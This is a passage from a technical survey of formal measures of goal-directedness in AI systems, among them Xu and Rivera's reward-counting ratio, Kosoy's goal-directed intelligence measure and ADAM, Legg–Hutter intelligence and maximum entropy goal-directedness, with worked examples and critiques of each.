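In the basic version, every transition gets an independent reward between −1 and 1. The average of G over all deterministic policies is 1, because the probabilities in the numerator add up to 1. So if some policies score above 1, others must score below it.

A world with two rooms, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. At each step the walker stays where it is or crosses to the other room, so there are four deterministic policies and four rewards. If the discount factor is very close to 1, an optimal walker settles into the loop with the highest average reward. The loops are staying in A, staying in B, and going back and forth. Going back and forth averages two random rewards, so an extreme result is less likely. It has the highest average with probability 7/24, and each of the other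 loops does with probability 17/48.

Dividing by 1/4 gives G ≈ 1.42 for "get to A and stay there", the same for B, and G ≈ 1.17 for always crossing. "Stay wherever you are" gets almost 0. It maximises the contrived reward of 1 for staying and 0 for crossing, but it maximises very few rewards near that one, because a patient walker should move to whichever room gives even slightly more reward.

Counting rewards does not by itself favour simple ones. To favour them, Xu and Rivera use sparsity, which means rewarding only some transitions and giving the rest nothing or almost nothing. In their basic sparse version, the number of rewarded transitions is equally likely to be anywhere from one to all, so on average about half are rewarded. Like Ng and Russell's penalty, the number of rewarded transitions does not account for patterns in the rewards.

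Working out G directly is hard, because only a tiny share of rewards favours any particular policy. Xu and Rivera use a trick to avoid this. They generate many policies, half from random rewards and half at random, and train a classifier to tell which kind each one is. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward, then by Bayes' rule

G(π) = p / (1 − p).

A probability of 0.8 therefore means G = 4, or a saving of 2 bits. The trick works best for small savings. A saving of 100 bits, which is possible on the ten-by-ten grid, would require a classifier accurate enough to output a probability within 10⁻³⁰ of 1. Xu and Rivera anticipate such numerical problems and suggest multiplying several ratios, each between sampling methods that are closer together.

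### Random worlds and a taxi

The first experiment used 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions, one of which always let the system stay put. The classifiers were given the policy or some of its features, but never the reward. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, as in the two rooms. The next most useful was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits. Policies that came from rewards stayed put less often and kept more options open. Xu and Rivera connect this with power-seeking, though in a ten-state world that can only mean keeping more states within reach.

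The result depended on the structure of the worlds. When the transition probabilities were random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly, and the most common one appeared at most three times. But this test could detect only a strong preference. If these worlds also had ten states and four actions, there were about a million policies, and one with G = 10 would appear only 0.1 times on average.

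The classifiers also failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. Xu, Ngo and Soto say the two methods gave nearly the same results in these worlds. This matters for the triviality objection because sparsity was supposed to stand in for a short description in the measure.

The next test was Taxi, a standard environment with 500 states and six actions, where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off. Finding exactly optimal policies was no longer practical, so Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones. The classifiers learned to tell these apart fairly well, but they may have learned to recognise some side effect of the training rather than goal-directedness.

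An early write-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, was optimistic and reported that the ratings matched intuitions on new policies. It also noted that the ratings of ordinary taxi policies began to decline once their training went beyond 10,000 episodes. The later paper calls the tests inconclusive, and some of its results look worse than that:

- Policies altered at random so that they stayed put less often scored higher than the trained policies they came from, which surprised the researchers.
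- Changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops hardly affected the ratings.
- Replacing every action in those altered policies with a different one, while leaving the taxi still wherever it had been still before, also made no difference.

The last test is the most damaging, because a taxi that does something different in every state should not look just as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera infer that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often the policy stays put. This means the Taxi ratings can't be taken as measurements of G, but it doesn't refute the ratio, because a perfect classifier would still give the correct G.

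### A language model

In the last experiment, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on school mathematics problems. The "dense" copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and the "sparse" copies on only one or ten random tokens. Xu and Rivera then applied a classifier to the models' internal activations. When tested on copies trained with a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier still ranked them in the expected order, from the one-token models as the most sparse to the dense models as the least. It also labelled a model as sparse about 66 per cent of the time when that model had been trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

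This seems to have little to do with goals. Feedback on a random token pushes the model, on average, in much the same direction as feedback on all tokens, but with more noise. The sparse and dense copies were therefore learning the same task, and neither had a simpler goal than the other. The classifier may have detected how noisy the training was. Xu and Rivera say that it might be picking up quirks of their training process and describe the work as quite preliminary.

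Anthropic reports measurements of coherence in frontier models that test whether their failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective or like a "hot mess" of unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour. The work builds on a 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein, in which experts judged that smarter entities behave less coherently. Such measurements could show whether a model's mistakes tend in one direction, but predictable behaviour need not come from a goal with a short description, since a fixed table of random arrows is also perfectly predictable.

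## Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's measure depends on how hard it is to do as well as a policy does, whereas Xu and Rivera's ratio depends on how many reward functions favour the policy. A policy scores highly on Kosoy's measure if some goal is simple to state but only complicated policies achieve it as well as that policy does.

Kosoy wanted to know how far a system's behaviour alone can show whether it has a goal and what that goal is. In her setting, rewards may depend on the whole history, and the system has a prior ζ over environments.

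The simplest definition would call π goal-directed if it is optimal for some prior and some utility function. Contrived rewards and disaster beliefs make this condition trivial, so the next idea is to require that the prior and utility function have short descriptions. Description lengths are fixed only up to a constant, so these must be short relative to something, and the obvious choice is the policy's description length. The intentional stance would then be worth taking when K(π) is much larger than K(U) + K(ζ). The earlier bound on K(π) rules this out, so Kosoy concluded that the measure also had to count the work of turning a goal into behaviour.

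### Five costs

She treats a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads an observation, gives an action and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A circuit of logic gates carries out the step, and a program prints the circuit. This gives five costs:

- description: the length of the program
- computation time: the size of the circuit
- computation space: the depth of the circuit or the number of bits needed to name a state, whichever is larger
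- precomputation time: how long the program runs
- precomputation space: how much memory the program needs

For a neural network, precomputation corresponds to training and computation to using the trained network. The complexity C is a weighted sum of the five quantities, using the logarithms of the two times. Kosoy suggests giving description length a weight of 1 per bit. Utility functions have the same kind of complexity, so one that takes a lot of computation to evaluate has high complexity even if its description is short.

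The logarithms make searching for an answer count the same as storing it, as with the lock in the earlier example. If the lock has 100 switches, storing the setting counts as 100, and so does searching through all 2¹⁰⁰ settings beforehand, with computation weighted at 1. Storing 40 of the switches and searching for the other 60 also counts as 100. Without the logarithm, the full search would count as about 10³⁰.

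The measure counts the two kinds of space without taking a logarithm, so their weights, which Kosoy leaves open, matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a 50,000-byte program trains a chess network with a billion bytes of parameters. If the training takes 10²⁵ steps, its time adds only 83 to the total. But the program has to hold the parameters in memory. If each bit of space has a weight of 1, that adds 8 billion, as much as listing the parameters would. If space has a weight of zero, the total is little more than the 400,000 bits of the program.

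### The definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here "at least as well" means that π′ has at least as much expected utility as π under U and ζ. The standard prior ζ₀ gives each environment a weight proportional to 2^(−C). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous sections, which Kosoy uses as a penalty on the system's prior.

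If the prior and the goal "the lock is open" have a combined description length of 60, a policy that opens the lock immediately scores 100 − 60 = 40. The right-hand side includes no planner, so searching adds only to the policy's description length.

The condition covers every policy that does as well as π because π may be needlessly complicated. For example, a chess program might also flash a lamp in a fixed pattern of a million random bits. Any description of its policy takes at least a million bits, and if the definition used C(π), it would count them all as intelligence. But the same program without the lamp wins just as often, so the flashes don't add to its measured intelligence. The utility function could include the pattern, but C(U) would then rise by a million bits too.

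The policy doesn't have to be optimal. For a mediocre chess player, the measure uses the shortest program that plays at least that well. If no finite machine does as well as π, then π's score is infinite and Kosoy calls it "perfectly goal-directed". Such a policy must be optimal, because if a better one existed, some finite machine would approximate it closely enough to beat π.

### The wrapper

A reader of Kosoy's proposal objected that a "wrapper" of a few lines of code can turn any policy into a contrived reward function, so every policy seems to be a reward maximiser with almost no extra description length. Kosoy replied that this extra length is very large by her standard. The wrapped reward function contains the policy, so C(U) ≈ C(π) and g ≈ 0. To score high, a policy needs a utility function with a much shorter description than its own, so the extra length has to be "substantially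 negative".

The reader then asked how that could ever happen, since any trick that compresses the reward also compresses the policy. The wrapper turns one into the other, so C(π) can never be much larger than C(U). Kosoy agreed that this is true of the wrapped reward, but said it needn't be true of other rewards. In the lock example, a reward for setting the 100 switches exactly as the policy does has a complexity of about 100 and gives a score of about zero, while "the lock is open" gives a score of 40. A policy's score comes from the best available prior and utility function, so a bad pair doesn't lower it. This seems to answer the objection about contrived utility functions completely, but contrived priors are harder to deal with.

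### Dropping the charge for computation

Kosoy later corrected her view that the measure had to count computation. In the unbounded version, Kolmogorov complexity K replaces C, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior over environments:

K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

The bound on K(π) may not make this empty again, because it assumes that a program can work out the best policy, and here there may be no such program. The Solomonoff prior is a mixture of all computable environments, and no program can compute that mixture, because doing so would require knowing which programs ever produce output.

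The system can't have a computable prior instead. For any computable prior, a short program can compute at each step which of two observations is less likely under the prior, and output that one. The prior's probability for the resulting sequence then falls by at least half at every step. The Solomonoff prior assigns a fixed positive weight to that sequence, so D(ζ₀‖ζ) is infinite.

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, is the standard example of a perfectly goal-directed policy in this sense. It takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. Computable policies can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's performance, but they need longer and longer programs to do so, and none reaches it.

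### Legg–Hutter intelligence and dogmatic priors

AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure that Shane Legg and Hutter published in 2007. Legg–Hutter intelligence is a policy's average success over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν V_ν(π), with for example w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)),

where V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures success at earning the rewards that the environments hand out. A system that is as good at avoiding reward as AIXI is at earning it gets the lowest possible score. On Kosoy's measure the two are about equally goal-directed, because "as little reward as possible" takes only a few more bits to state than "as much as possible".

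The weights w_ν depend on the universal machine, the programming language in which one measures K(ν). This matters little for prediction, since changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can determine which actions are optimal. They take any computable policy π and add an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture as long as the system follows π, but never gives reward again once the system departs from π. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the usual mixture gets ε/2. The only optimal action is then the one π prescribes, as long as π has an expected reward above ε. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". A system with this prior never learns that it could depart from π without losing all future reward, because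 its observations are the same either way until it departs.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original Legg–Hutter measure. One can also choose the universal machine so that any given computable policy, including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They would like to exclude such machines as unnatural, but if the test is whether a machine has a short translation to and from a reference machine, someone must still choose the reference machine.

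Kosoy says her measure avoids this because changing the universal machine changes g, like K, by at most a constant. The policy "do nothing" has a very short description, and no policy's score exceeds its complexity, so "do nothing" can't score highly under any prior.

As written, however, D(ζ₀‖ζ) doesn't stop dogmatic priors from raising the score of a complicated policy. Suppose π makes 1,000 random moves with four choices at each, which takes 2,000 bits to describe. Let the prior ζ give weight 1 − ε to a world that gives full reward at every step until the system first departs from these moves and nothing afterwards, and weight ε to ζ₀. Then D(ζ₀‖ζ) is at most log₂(1/ε) bits, however complicated the moves are. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistake on the thousandth move loses about 1/23,000 of the total reward, so ε = 2⁻¹⁶ is small enough that every mistake lowers the expected reward.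 Any policy that does as well as π must therefore contain all 1,000 moves, which takes about 2,000 bits. Subtracting at most 16 bits for the prior and perhaps 50 for the goal "collect reward" leaves these random moves with a score above 1,900.

By Leike and Hutter's figures, running the ordinary universal machine on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, while running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one can take more than K(π). The divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) corresponds to the smaller number, but the measure would have to use the larger one to penalise contrived beliefs.

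### The 2023 formula

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a later version that does have this penalty. She calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, and Xu and Rivera quote it when they compare her approach with theirs:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

M is a universal machine that determines the system's prior, ζ_M, which is the Solomonoff prior in M's language. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U and ζ_M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest joint description of the utility function U and the machine M in a fixed reference language. "Sup" means the highest value that any choice of U and M reaches or approaches.

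Making the 1,000 random moves optimal by threats now requires describing a machine with those threats built in. That description takes about 2,000 bits, which cancels the 2,000 bits of the policy.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists some easily checked properties of g. AIXI's score is infinite. A computable policy π scores at most K(π), up to a constant, because π is one of the policies that do as well as π. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, and changing the reference machine changes the score only by a constant. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in the description of π that contribute to its agency.

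Finite scores change with the reference language, so the only language-independent distinction is between finite and infinite scores. Every system that anyone can build has a finite score.

A commenter on the article found a more serious problem. A computable approximation to AIXI consists of a general algorithm, a utility function U and a number n that sets how thorough the approximation is. An enormous n can have a very short description, since a few symbols can define a fast-growing function such as Ackermann's. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,000 bits, U takes 5,000 and n takes 50. The whole policy then takes about 6,050 bits, so its score for the goal U is at most about 1,050, however well it performs. A much more thorough approximation might add only ten more bits.

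The same bound on K(π) applies here to computable systems with an explicit goal and an explicit search. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and so expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computation, as her original C does. Her correction shows that a measure can make sense mathematically without counting computation, but such a measure gives low scores to some of the systems that most clearly pursue goals.

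### Optimisation power and random policies

Kosoy notes that for a fixed prior and utility function, g is essentially the same as "optimisation power", a measure by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Optimisation power is log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved. If P is 1/1,024, for example, the optimisation power is 10 bits. To get g, one treats the policy as the outcome and gives each policy a weight of 2^(−C).

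*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also defines a variant, g′, with exactly this form. It replaces min K(π′) with log₂(1/P), where P is the probability that a randomly drawn program gives a policy at least as good as π. The simplest such policy contributes 2^(−K) to P, so g′ can't exceed g by more than a constant. g′ could be lower than g if a great many slightly longer programs do equally well. Whether the two always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

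Xu and Rivera state that random policies score near zero, which is the desired result, but Kosoy only conjectures the general claim. The conjecture is that if a program generates policies by tossing coins, their average score is at most about the length of the program. If so, 1,000 random moves should score almost nothing, even though they take 2,000 bits to describe, because the program that produces them is very short.

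For g′, a counting argument supports this. Suppose a utility function and machine together take k bits to describe. To score m bits with them, a random policy has to be in the top 2^(−(k+m)) fraction of such policies, which has a probability of at most 2^(−(k+m)). These probabilities add up to at most 2^(−m) over all pairs, since the weights 2^(−k) add up to no more than 1. A random policy will score 20 bits above the length of its generator less than one time in a million, apart from a constant. The penalty K(U, M) is just large enough to make up for searching through so many goals. The argument doesn't settle the conjecture for g, which can be larger than g′.

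Kosoy raises three other open questions: how hard it is to calculate a given policy's score, how hard it is to produce a policy with a given score, and how densely the possible scores are spaced. For a policy that runs on a machine with n internal states, the score can't exceed the length of the machine's table, which grows like n log n. With 1,000 states, two possible observations and four actions, the table takes about 24,000 bits. Nobody has shown whether machines of this size can score close to that limit, or whether almost all of them score far below it.

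### Does a high score fix the goal?

A high score means that at least one goal explains the behaviour well, but other goals might too. Kosoy originally conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. More exactly, if a policy scores at least g with each of two pairs of prior and utility function, and g is large enough, any policy that is optimal for one pair should be nearly optimal for the other. She considered this conjecture especially important because it goes against Stuart Armstrong's claim that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences. In a later comment, she said she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work.

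A reader pointed out that the conjecture, even if true, wouldn't identify the utility function, since different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she didn't need to identify it. She aims to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, ideally better than the observed system can, for instance by using more computing power. If the observed policy is already optimal, one can copy it.

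The 2023 article tries a narrower conjecture. It takes the prior as known and considers a policy that is exactly optimal for two utility functions, U₁ and U₂. The conjecture was that the two must be "locally equivalent", meaning that around any history, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Such a change makes no difference to choices between gambles. (Squaring all the utilities would keep their order but could change which gamble is better, so it doesn't count as equivalent.)

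Another reader asked about a program that plays Go. If a position that never comes up had a utility of −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy would presumably stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. In her counterexample, U₂ equals U₁ except after an action the policy never takes, where U₂ is always zero. Zero is the lowest possible utility in her setting, so the change only makes the unused action less attractive and the policy remains optimal.

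The altered function may take only a few more bits to describe than the original, so a preference for short descriptions is only a weak reason to reject it. The mistake may be harmless if the system never has a reason to take that action, but it would matter to someone who used the inferred utility function in a new situation where the action was useful. The article now says that other versions of the conjecture might be true, and Kosoy has suggested some possible repairs.

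### Finding agents in a physical world

All these versions start with a policy, so they require a prior choice of boundary between the system and its environment, and of what counts as an observation or an action. Oesterheld faced the same difficulty with patterns of cells. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, presents a decision theory that doesn't assume this boundary. Its hypotheses cover both physical states and computations, and an operation called the "bridge transform" determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs.

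Kosoy plans to combine this measure with ADAM. The physical theory would identify which computations are running, and the measure would identify which of them are agents. Together they would form an "agent detector" that takes a hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. She wants to use it to build an AI that identifies its user, infers the user's goals and pursues them more effectively than the user could. The plan is still informal, and she doesn't know how the detector would work for humans in practice.

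The physical version of the measure is also less behaviourist than the original. It treats an agent as a program running on a computer that the program can use for its own calculations, and the agent's policy includes those calculations as well as its outward actions. Two systems that do the same things for different internal reasons, like the two parked cars in Grace's example, can therefore have different policies.

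In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on its open problems but hadn't found new ones either. She thought the strongest objection was to the theory's "monotonicity principle", a constraint on what an agent can value that seems to conflict with human preferences. A later note in the 2023 article reports a "seemingly satisfactory" solution. More recent papers by Kosoy and her collaborators deal with learning theory, including learners that may give several answers at once and decisions based on models that leave some probabilities open.

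## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kosoy's measure takes a minimum over all programs, which nobody can compute in general. MacDermott and colleagues designed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that ran on a laptop. MEG scores a system by how much better its actions can be predicted by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. It doesn't count the bits needed to describe the utility function, so it needs another way to guard against contrived ones.

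### The most random policy at each level of success

Predicting behaviour from a utility function U requires a planner. An ideal planner would predict that the system never makes a mistake, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each value of expected utility that some policy attains, they take the most random policy that attains it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes applied in 1957. The principle is to choose, among the probability distributions that fit what one knows, the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. Here the only assumption is how well the system does at U.

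Randomness here means causal entropy, the average uncertainty about each action given what the system can observe when it acts. Brian Ziebart and colleagues used it in 2010 for inverse reinforcement learning. Their method, maximum causal entropy, finds the most random policy that matches an expert on a list of features, and the reward it returns is always a weighted sum of those features. MEG replaces the list with a single constraint on expected utility, so U can be any function.

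The definition is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[ Σ (log π*(d) − log(1/A)) ].

The policies π* are the maximum entropy policies for U, d is the action the system takes at a decision, and A is the number of actions available there. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over runs in which the system follows π. Encoding the action takes −log π*(d) under the goal hypothesis and log A under a uniform guess, so MEG is the expected code length saved in one run by using the goal hypothesis instead of the uniform guess. This matches the earlier gain formula with the uniform guess as the rival and the lengths of U and the planner left out.

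MacDermott and colleagues work through an example with a mouse. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so that its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (The paper labels this policy 0.8, after the probability.) The most random policy with that expected utility is soft-optimal:

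exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = log 2.

The average log-probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's move is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so using the goal to predict the move saves 0.28 bits. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite and the score is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

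With more than one decision, the maximum entropy policies in a Markov decision process are still soft-optimal, and we can compute them by working backwards from the last step. The best β is the one at which the soft-optimal policy has the same expected utility as π. Raising β improves the prediction when π has higher expected utility than the soft-optimal policy, and lowering β improves it when π has lower expected utility. Predictive accuracy has a single peak in β, so a search that adjusts β this way can't get stuck at a lower local maximum.

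For a known U, the score therefore depends on π only through its expected utility. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right, also has an expected utility of 0.6. It therefore scores 0.19 too, although its behaviour is easier to predict.

Suppose a walker on the ten-by-ten grid is four rows and three columns from its goal and has exactly seven moves. Of the 4⁷ = 16,384 possible sequences of moves, 35 end at the goal. If U is 1 when the walker ends there and 0 otherwise, a walker that always succeeds scores log₂(16,384/35), or about 8.9 bits, however it chooses among the 35 routes. This equals Yudkowsky's optimisation power when the outcomes are sequences of moves.

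### Scale, sign and influence

Doubling every utility changes no preference between gambles, so it shouldn't change the score, but it would if β were fixed. With β = 1, the mouse that always finds the cheese gets an average log-probability of −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, as if it wanted the cheese more. For the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, predictions from 2U would be worse than a blind guess. MEG avoids this because the best β for 2U is half the best β for U, which gives the same policy. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying U by any nonzero number and adding any constant leaves the score unchanged.

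Multiplying the utility function by −1 also leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this fits with measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. A mouse that never gets the cheese must be responding to where the cheese is. Anyone who prefers a signed score can multiply MEG by −1 when the system does worse than random.

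*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale on which 0 is random performance, negative values are worse than random, and 1 means that the system does as well as its capabilities allow. A mouse whose sense of smell is right 80 per cent of the time could score 1, although it misses the cheese one time in five. The mouse's MEG depends on the model. If the model contains only the cheese's true location, MEG is 0.19. If the model also contains the smell, and the mouse always follows it, MEG is 0.69 because every choice is the best one given what the mouse knows.

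MEG lies between zero and the sum of log A over the decisions. It can't be negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the maximum entropy policies. It reaches the upper limit if π is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Every policy maximises a constant utility function, but MEG for that function is zero for every π, because the most random policy that attains its one possible value is the uniform policy.

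For the same reason, a system gets zero if U depends only on variables its actions don't affect, since all policies then have the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any. They object that behavioural definitions make such a mouse goal-directed. They concede in a footnote that MEG gives it zero, but add that zero is also the highest score anything could get there. In another of their examples, every direction leads into a black hole, and they think the verdict depends on how one models the choice. But if every choice has the same utility, MEG is zero however one draws the diagram.

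One limitation of MEG is that, in the grid without cheese, a mouse that searches every corner for cheese gets the same zero as a mouse with no interest in it. This is because MEG compares behaviour with what would work, not with what the mouse believes would work.

### Goals that nobody has specified

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. For example, one might suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three cases to try: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent. Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

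The score still depends on which target variables are chosen. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese, which is on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. No utility function of the mouse's final position alone predicts its moves better than chance, so its score for position is zero. Its score for position and cheese location together is 0.69. Similarly, the target variables must include the instruction for the score to show that a system follows it.

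An agent with a distant goal usually has reason to influence things that lie on the way to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about such "pseudo-terminal goals". If some variables S block every path in the causal diagram between the system's actions and the target T, then

MEG_T ≤ MEG_S.

The proof assigns each value of S the average utility that T has when S takes that value. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so they have the same maximum entropy policies and yield the same predictions. If a mouse wants to be full tonight, and whether it is full depends only on whether it eats the cheese, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards the cheese as towards being full.

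So an observer needn't look arbitrarily far ahead. A system that is goal-directed with respect to next week is also goal-directed with respect to tomorrow, if the variables for tomorrow include everything through which its actions affect next week. The theorem requires S to block every path. The mouse's final position lies between its move and whether it gets the cheese, yet the mouse scores zero for position and 0.69 for cheese. The theorem doesn't apply here because the cheese's location affects both the move and the result, and that path doesn't pass through the mouse's position.

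When the utility function U is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it along with β. If a neural network represents U, the search can stop at a suboptimal function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The walker starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing the walker an extra square up. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. To measure MEG without a known goal, they represented the class of utility functions with a small neural network that gives each square a value.

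The first experiment used epsilon-greedy policies with different error rates ε:

| ε | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Unknown goal | 26.1 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the walker becomes more random, as one would hope. The gap between the rows is more surprising. When only a tenth of its moves are random, the walker scores 2.4 for its actual goal and 26.1 for one the algorithm constructed. This is probably because the score for a known goal depends only on expected utility, which random moves beside a cliff greatly reduce. A soft-optimal planner makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this walker makes both equally often. When the algorithm can choose U, it can find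 one under which the same mistakes lose less utility.

In the second experiment the walker followed an optimal policy, and the goal region grew from one square to four, along the top row and down the right-hand column:

| Squares in the goal region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known goal | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Unknown goal | 34.3 ± 2.6 | 32.1 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.5 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

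The score for the known goal falls by about half as the goal gets easier, although it rises slightly at the last step. A good result is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well at the goal. The score for an unknown goal stays high because the walker always heads for the nearest goal squares. The walker therefore does just as well at a narrower goal that includes only those squares, and fewer policies do well at that narrower goal.

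With a single goal square, the unknown goal scores 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the known goal. Since the true reward is a function of the square, a flexible enough class should contain a function that scores at least 37.8. So the search probably missed the best function, and 34.3 is a lower bound.

One can also read the second table less favourably. A walker that was indifferent between four squares looks as if it wanted the nearest ones, because the algorithm fitted the goal to the walker's behaviour. A complexity penalty wouldn't necessarily prevent this. With four goal squares, the fitted goal scores 16.5 nats (about 24 bits) more than the real one, and specifying a couple of squares out of 40 takes only about ten bits. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses this kind of measure in an argument about human override of AI systems, therefore treats it as certifying that behaviour fits some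 utility function, but not that a particular function is the system's own.

### Keeping actions out of the goal

To keep out contrived utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues choose target variables, such as the states of a Markov decision process, that exclude the system's own actions. They mention a complexity penalty as the alternative.

Some exclusion is necessary. Suppose the target variables include both the system's observations and its actions, and let U_π give a point for every action that π would take. Each situation then has exactly one best action. As β grows, the soft-optimal policy's predictions approach certainty, and the score approaches its upper limit. Every deterministic policy on the grid therefore gets 2 bits a step, even one that follows a table of random arrows. MacDermott and colleagues state this result for a system's actions alone, but the utility function needs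 the observations too. For example, the mouse that always finds the cheese goes left as often as right, so it scores zero if the target variables include only its moves.

The same problem arises for stochastic policies. If U is the sum of log π(action) over the steps, the soft-optimal policy with β = 1 is π itself. So when the utility function can depend on both actions and observations, the unknown-goal score measures only how predictable behaviour is, that is, how far it is from uniformly random.

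Excluding actions works well in some cases but not in others. If the walker starts each run in a random cell, a reward on cells usually cannot reproduce a random table of arrows, because nearby arrows clash. But if the walker always starts in the same cell, random arrows soon lead it into a loop, often just back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Suppose U gives a point for each step spent in either cell. Away from the walls, three of the four moves leave the pair, so the walker's move is the only best one. Over a long run the walker scores nearly 2 bits a step, close to the maximum, even though U does not depend on actions.

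The exclusion fails completely if the target variables record the walker's cell at every step, because U can then reward one exact route, and that route determines nearly all the moves. Whether the exclusion answers the triviality objection in general therefore depends mostly on which variables someone chooses.

A complexity penalty leaves less to that person, but adding one to MEG wouldn't be enough. U_π for a random table of arrows takes about 200 bits to describe, and it only has to be described once. If the walker starts afresh in random cells and takes 1,000 steps in all, U_π saves 2,000 bits compared with uniform guessing, so the contrived goal still has a net saving of 1,800 bits. A plain copy of the table would predict the same moves and also take 200 bits. The penalty therefore works only when the goal is compared with a model that can store such a table, like the devices of Orseau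 and colleagues, whereas MEG compares it with a uniform guess, which can't store anything.

Because of the exclusion, MEG doesn't depend on a coding language or penalise a system whose real goal is complicated. The exclusion also leaves MEG easy to optimise by small adjustments to U, which is why MacDermott and colleagues hope to scale it up with larger neural networks. But it also makes MEG miss some real goals, like that of the chess player who wants to win without cheating. A language model's actions are the words it produces, and MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring its goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. One would have to choose something the text affects, such as what a reader does next.

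### Shifts in the situation and in the variables

MEG averages only over situations that the system actually reaches. Suppose two walkers have identical policies except in the starting cell. The first turns left there, into a region where both would head straight for an exit. The second turns right, into a region where both would move at random. The first scores highly and the second scores close to zero. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one set of circumstances may also fail to predict it in another, if the system was really pursuing something that was only correlated with that goal.

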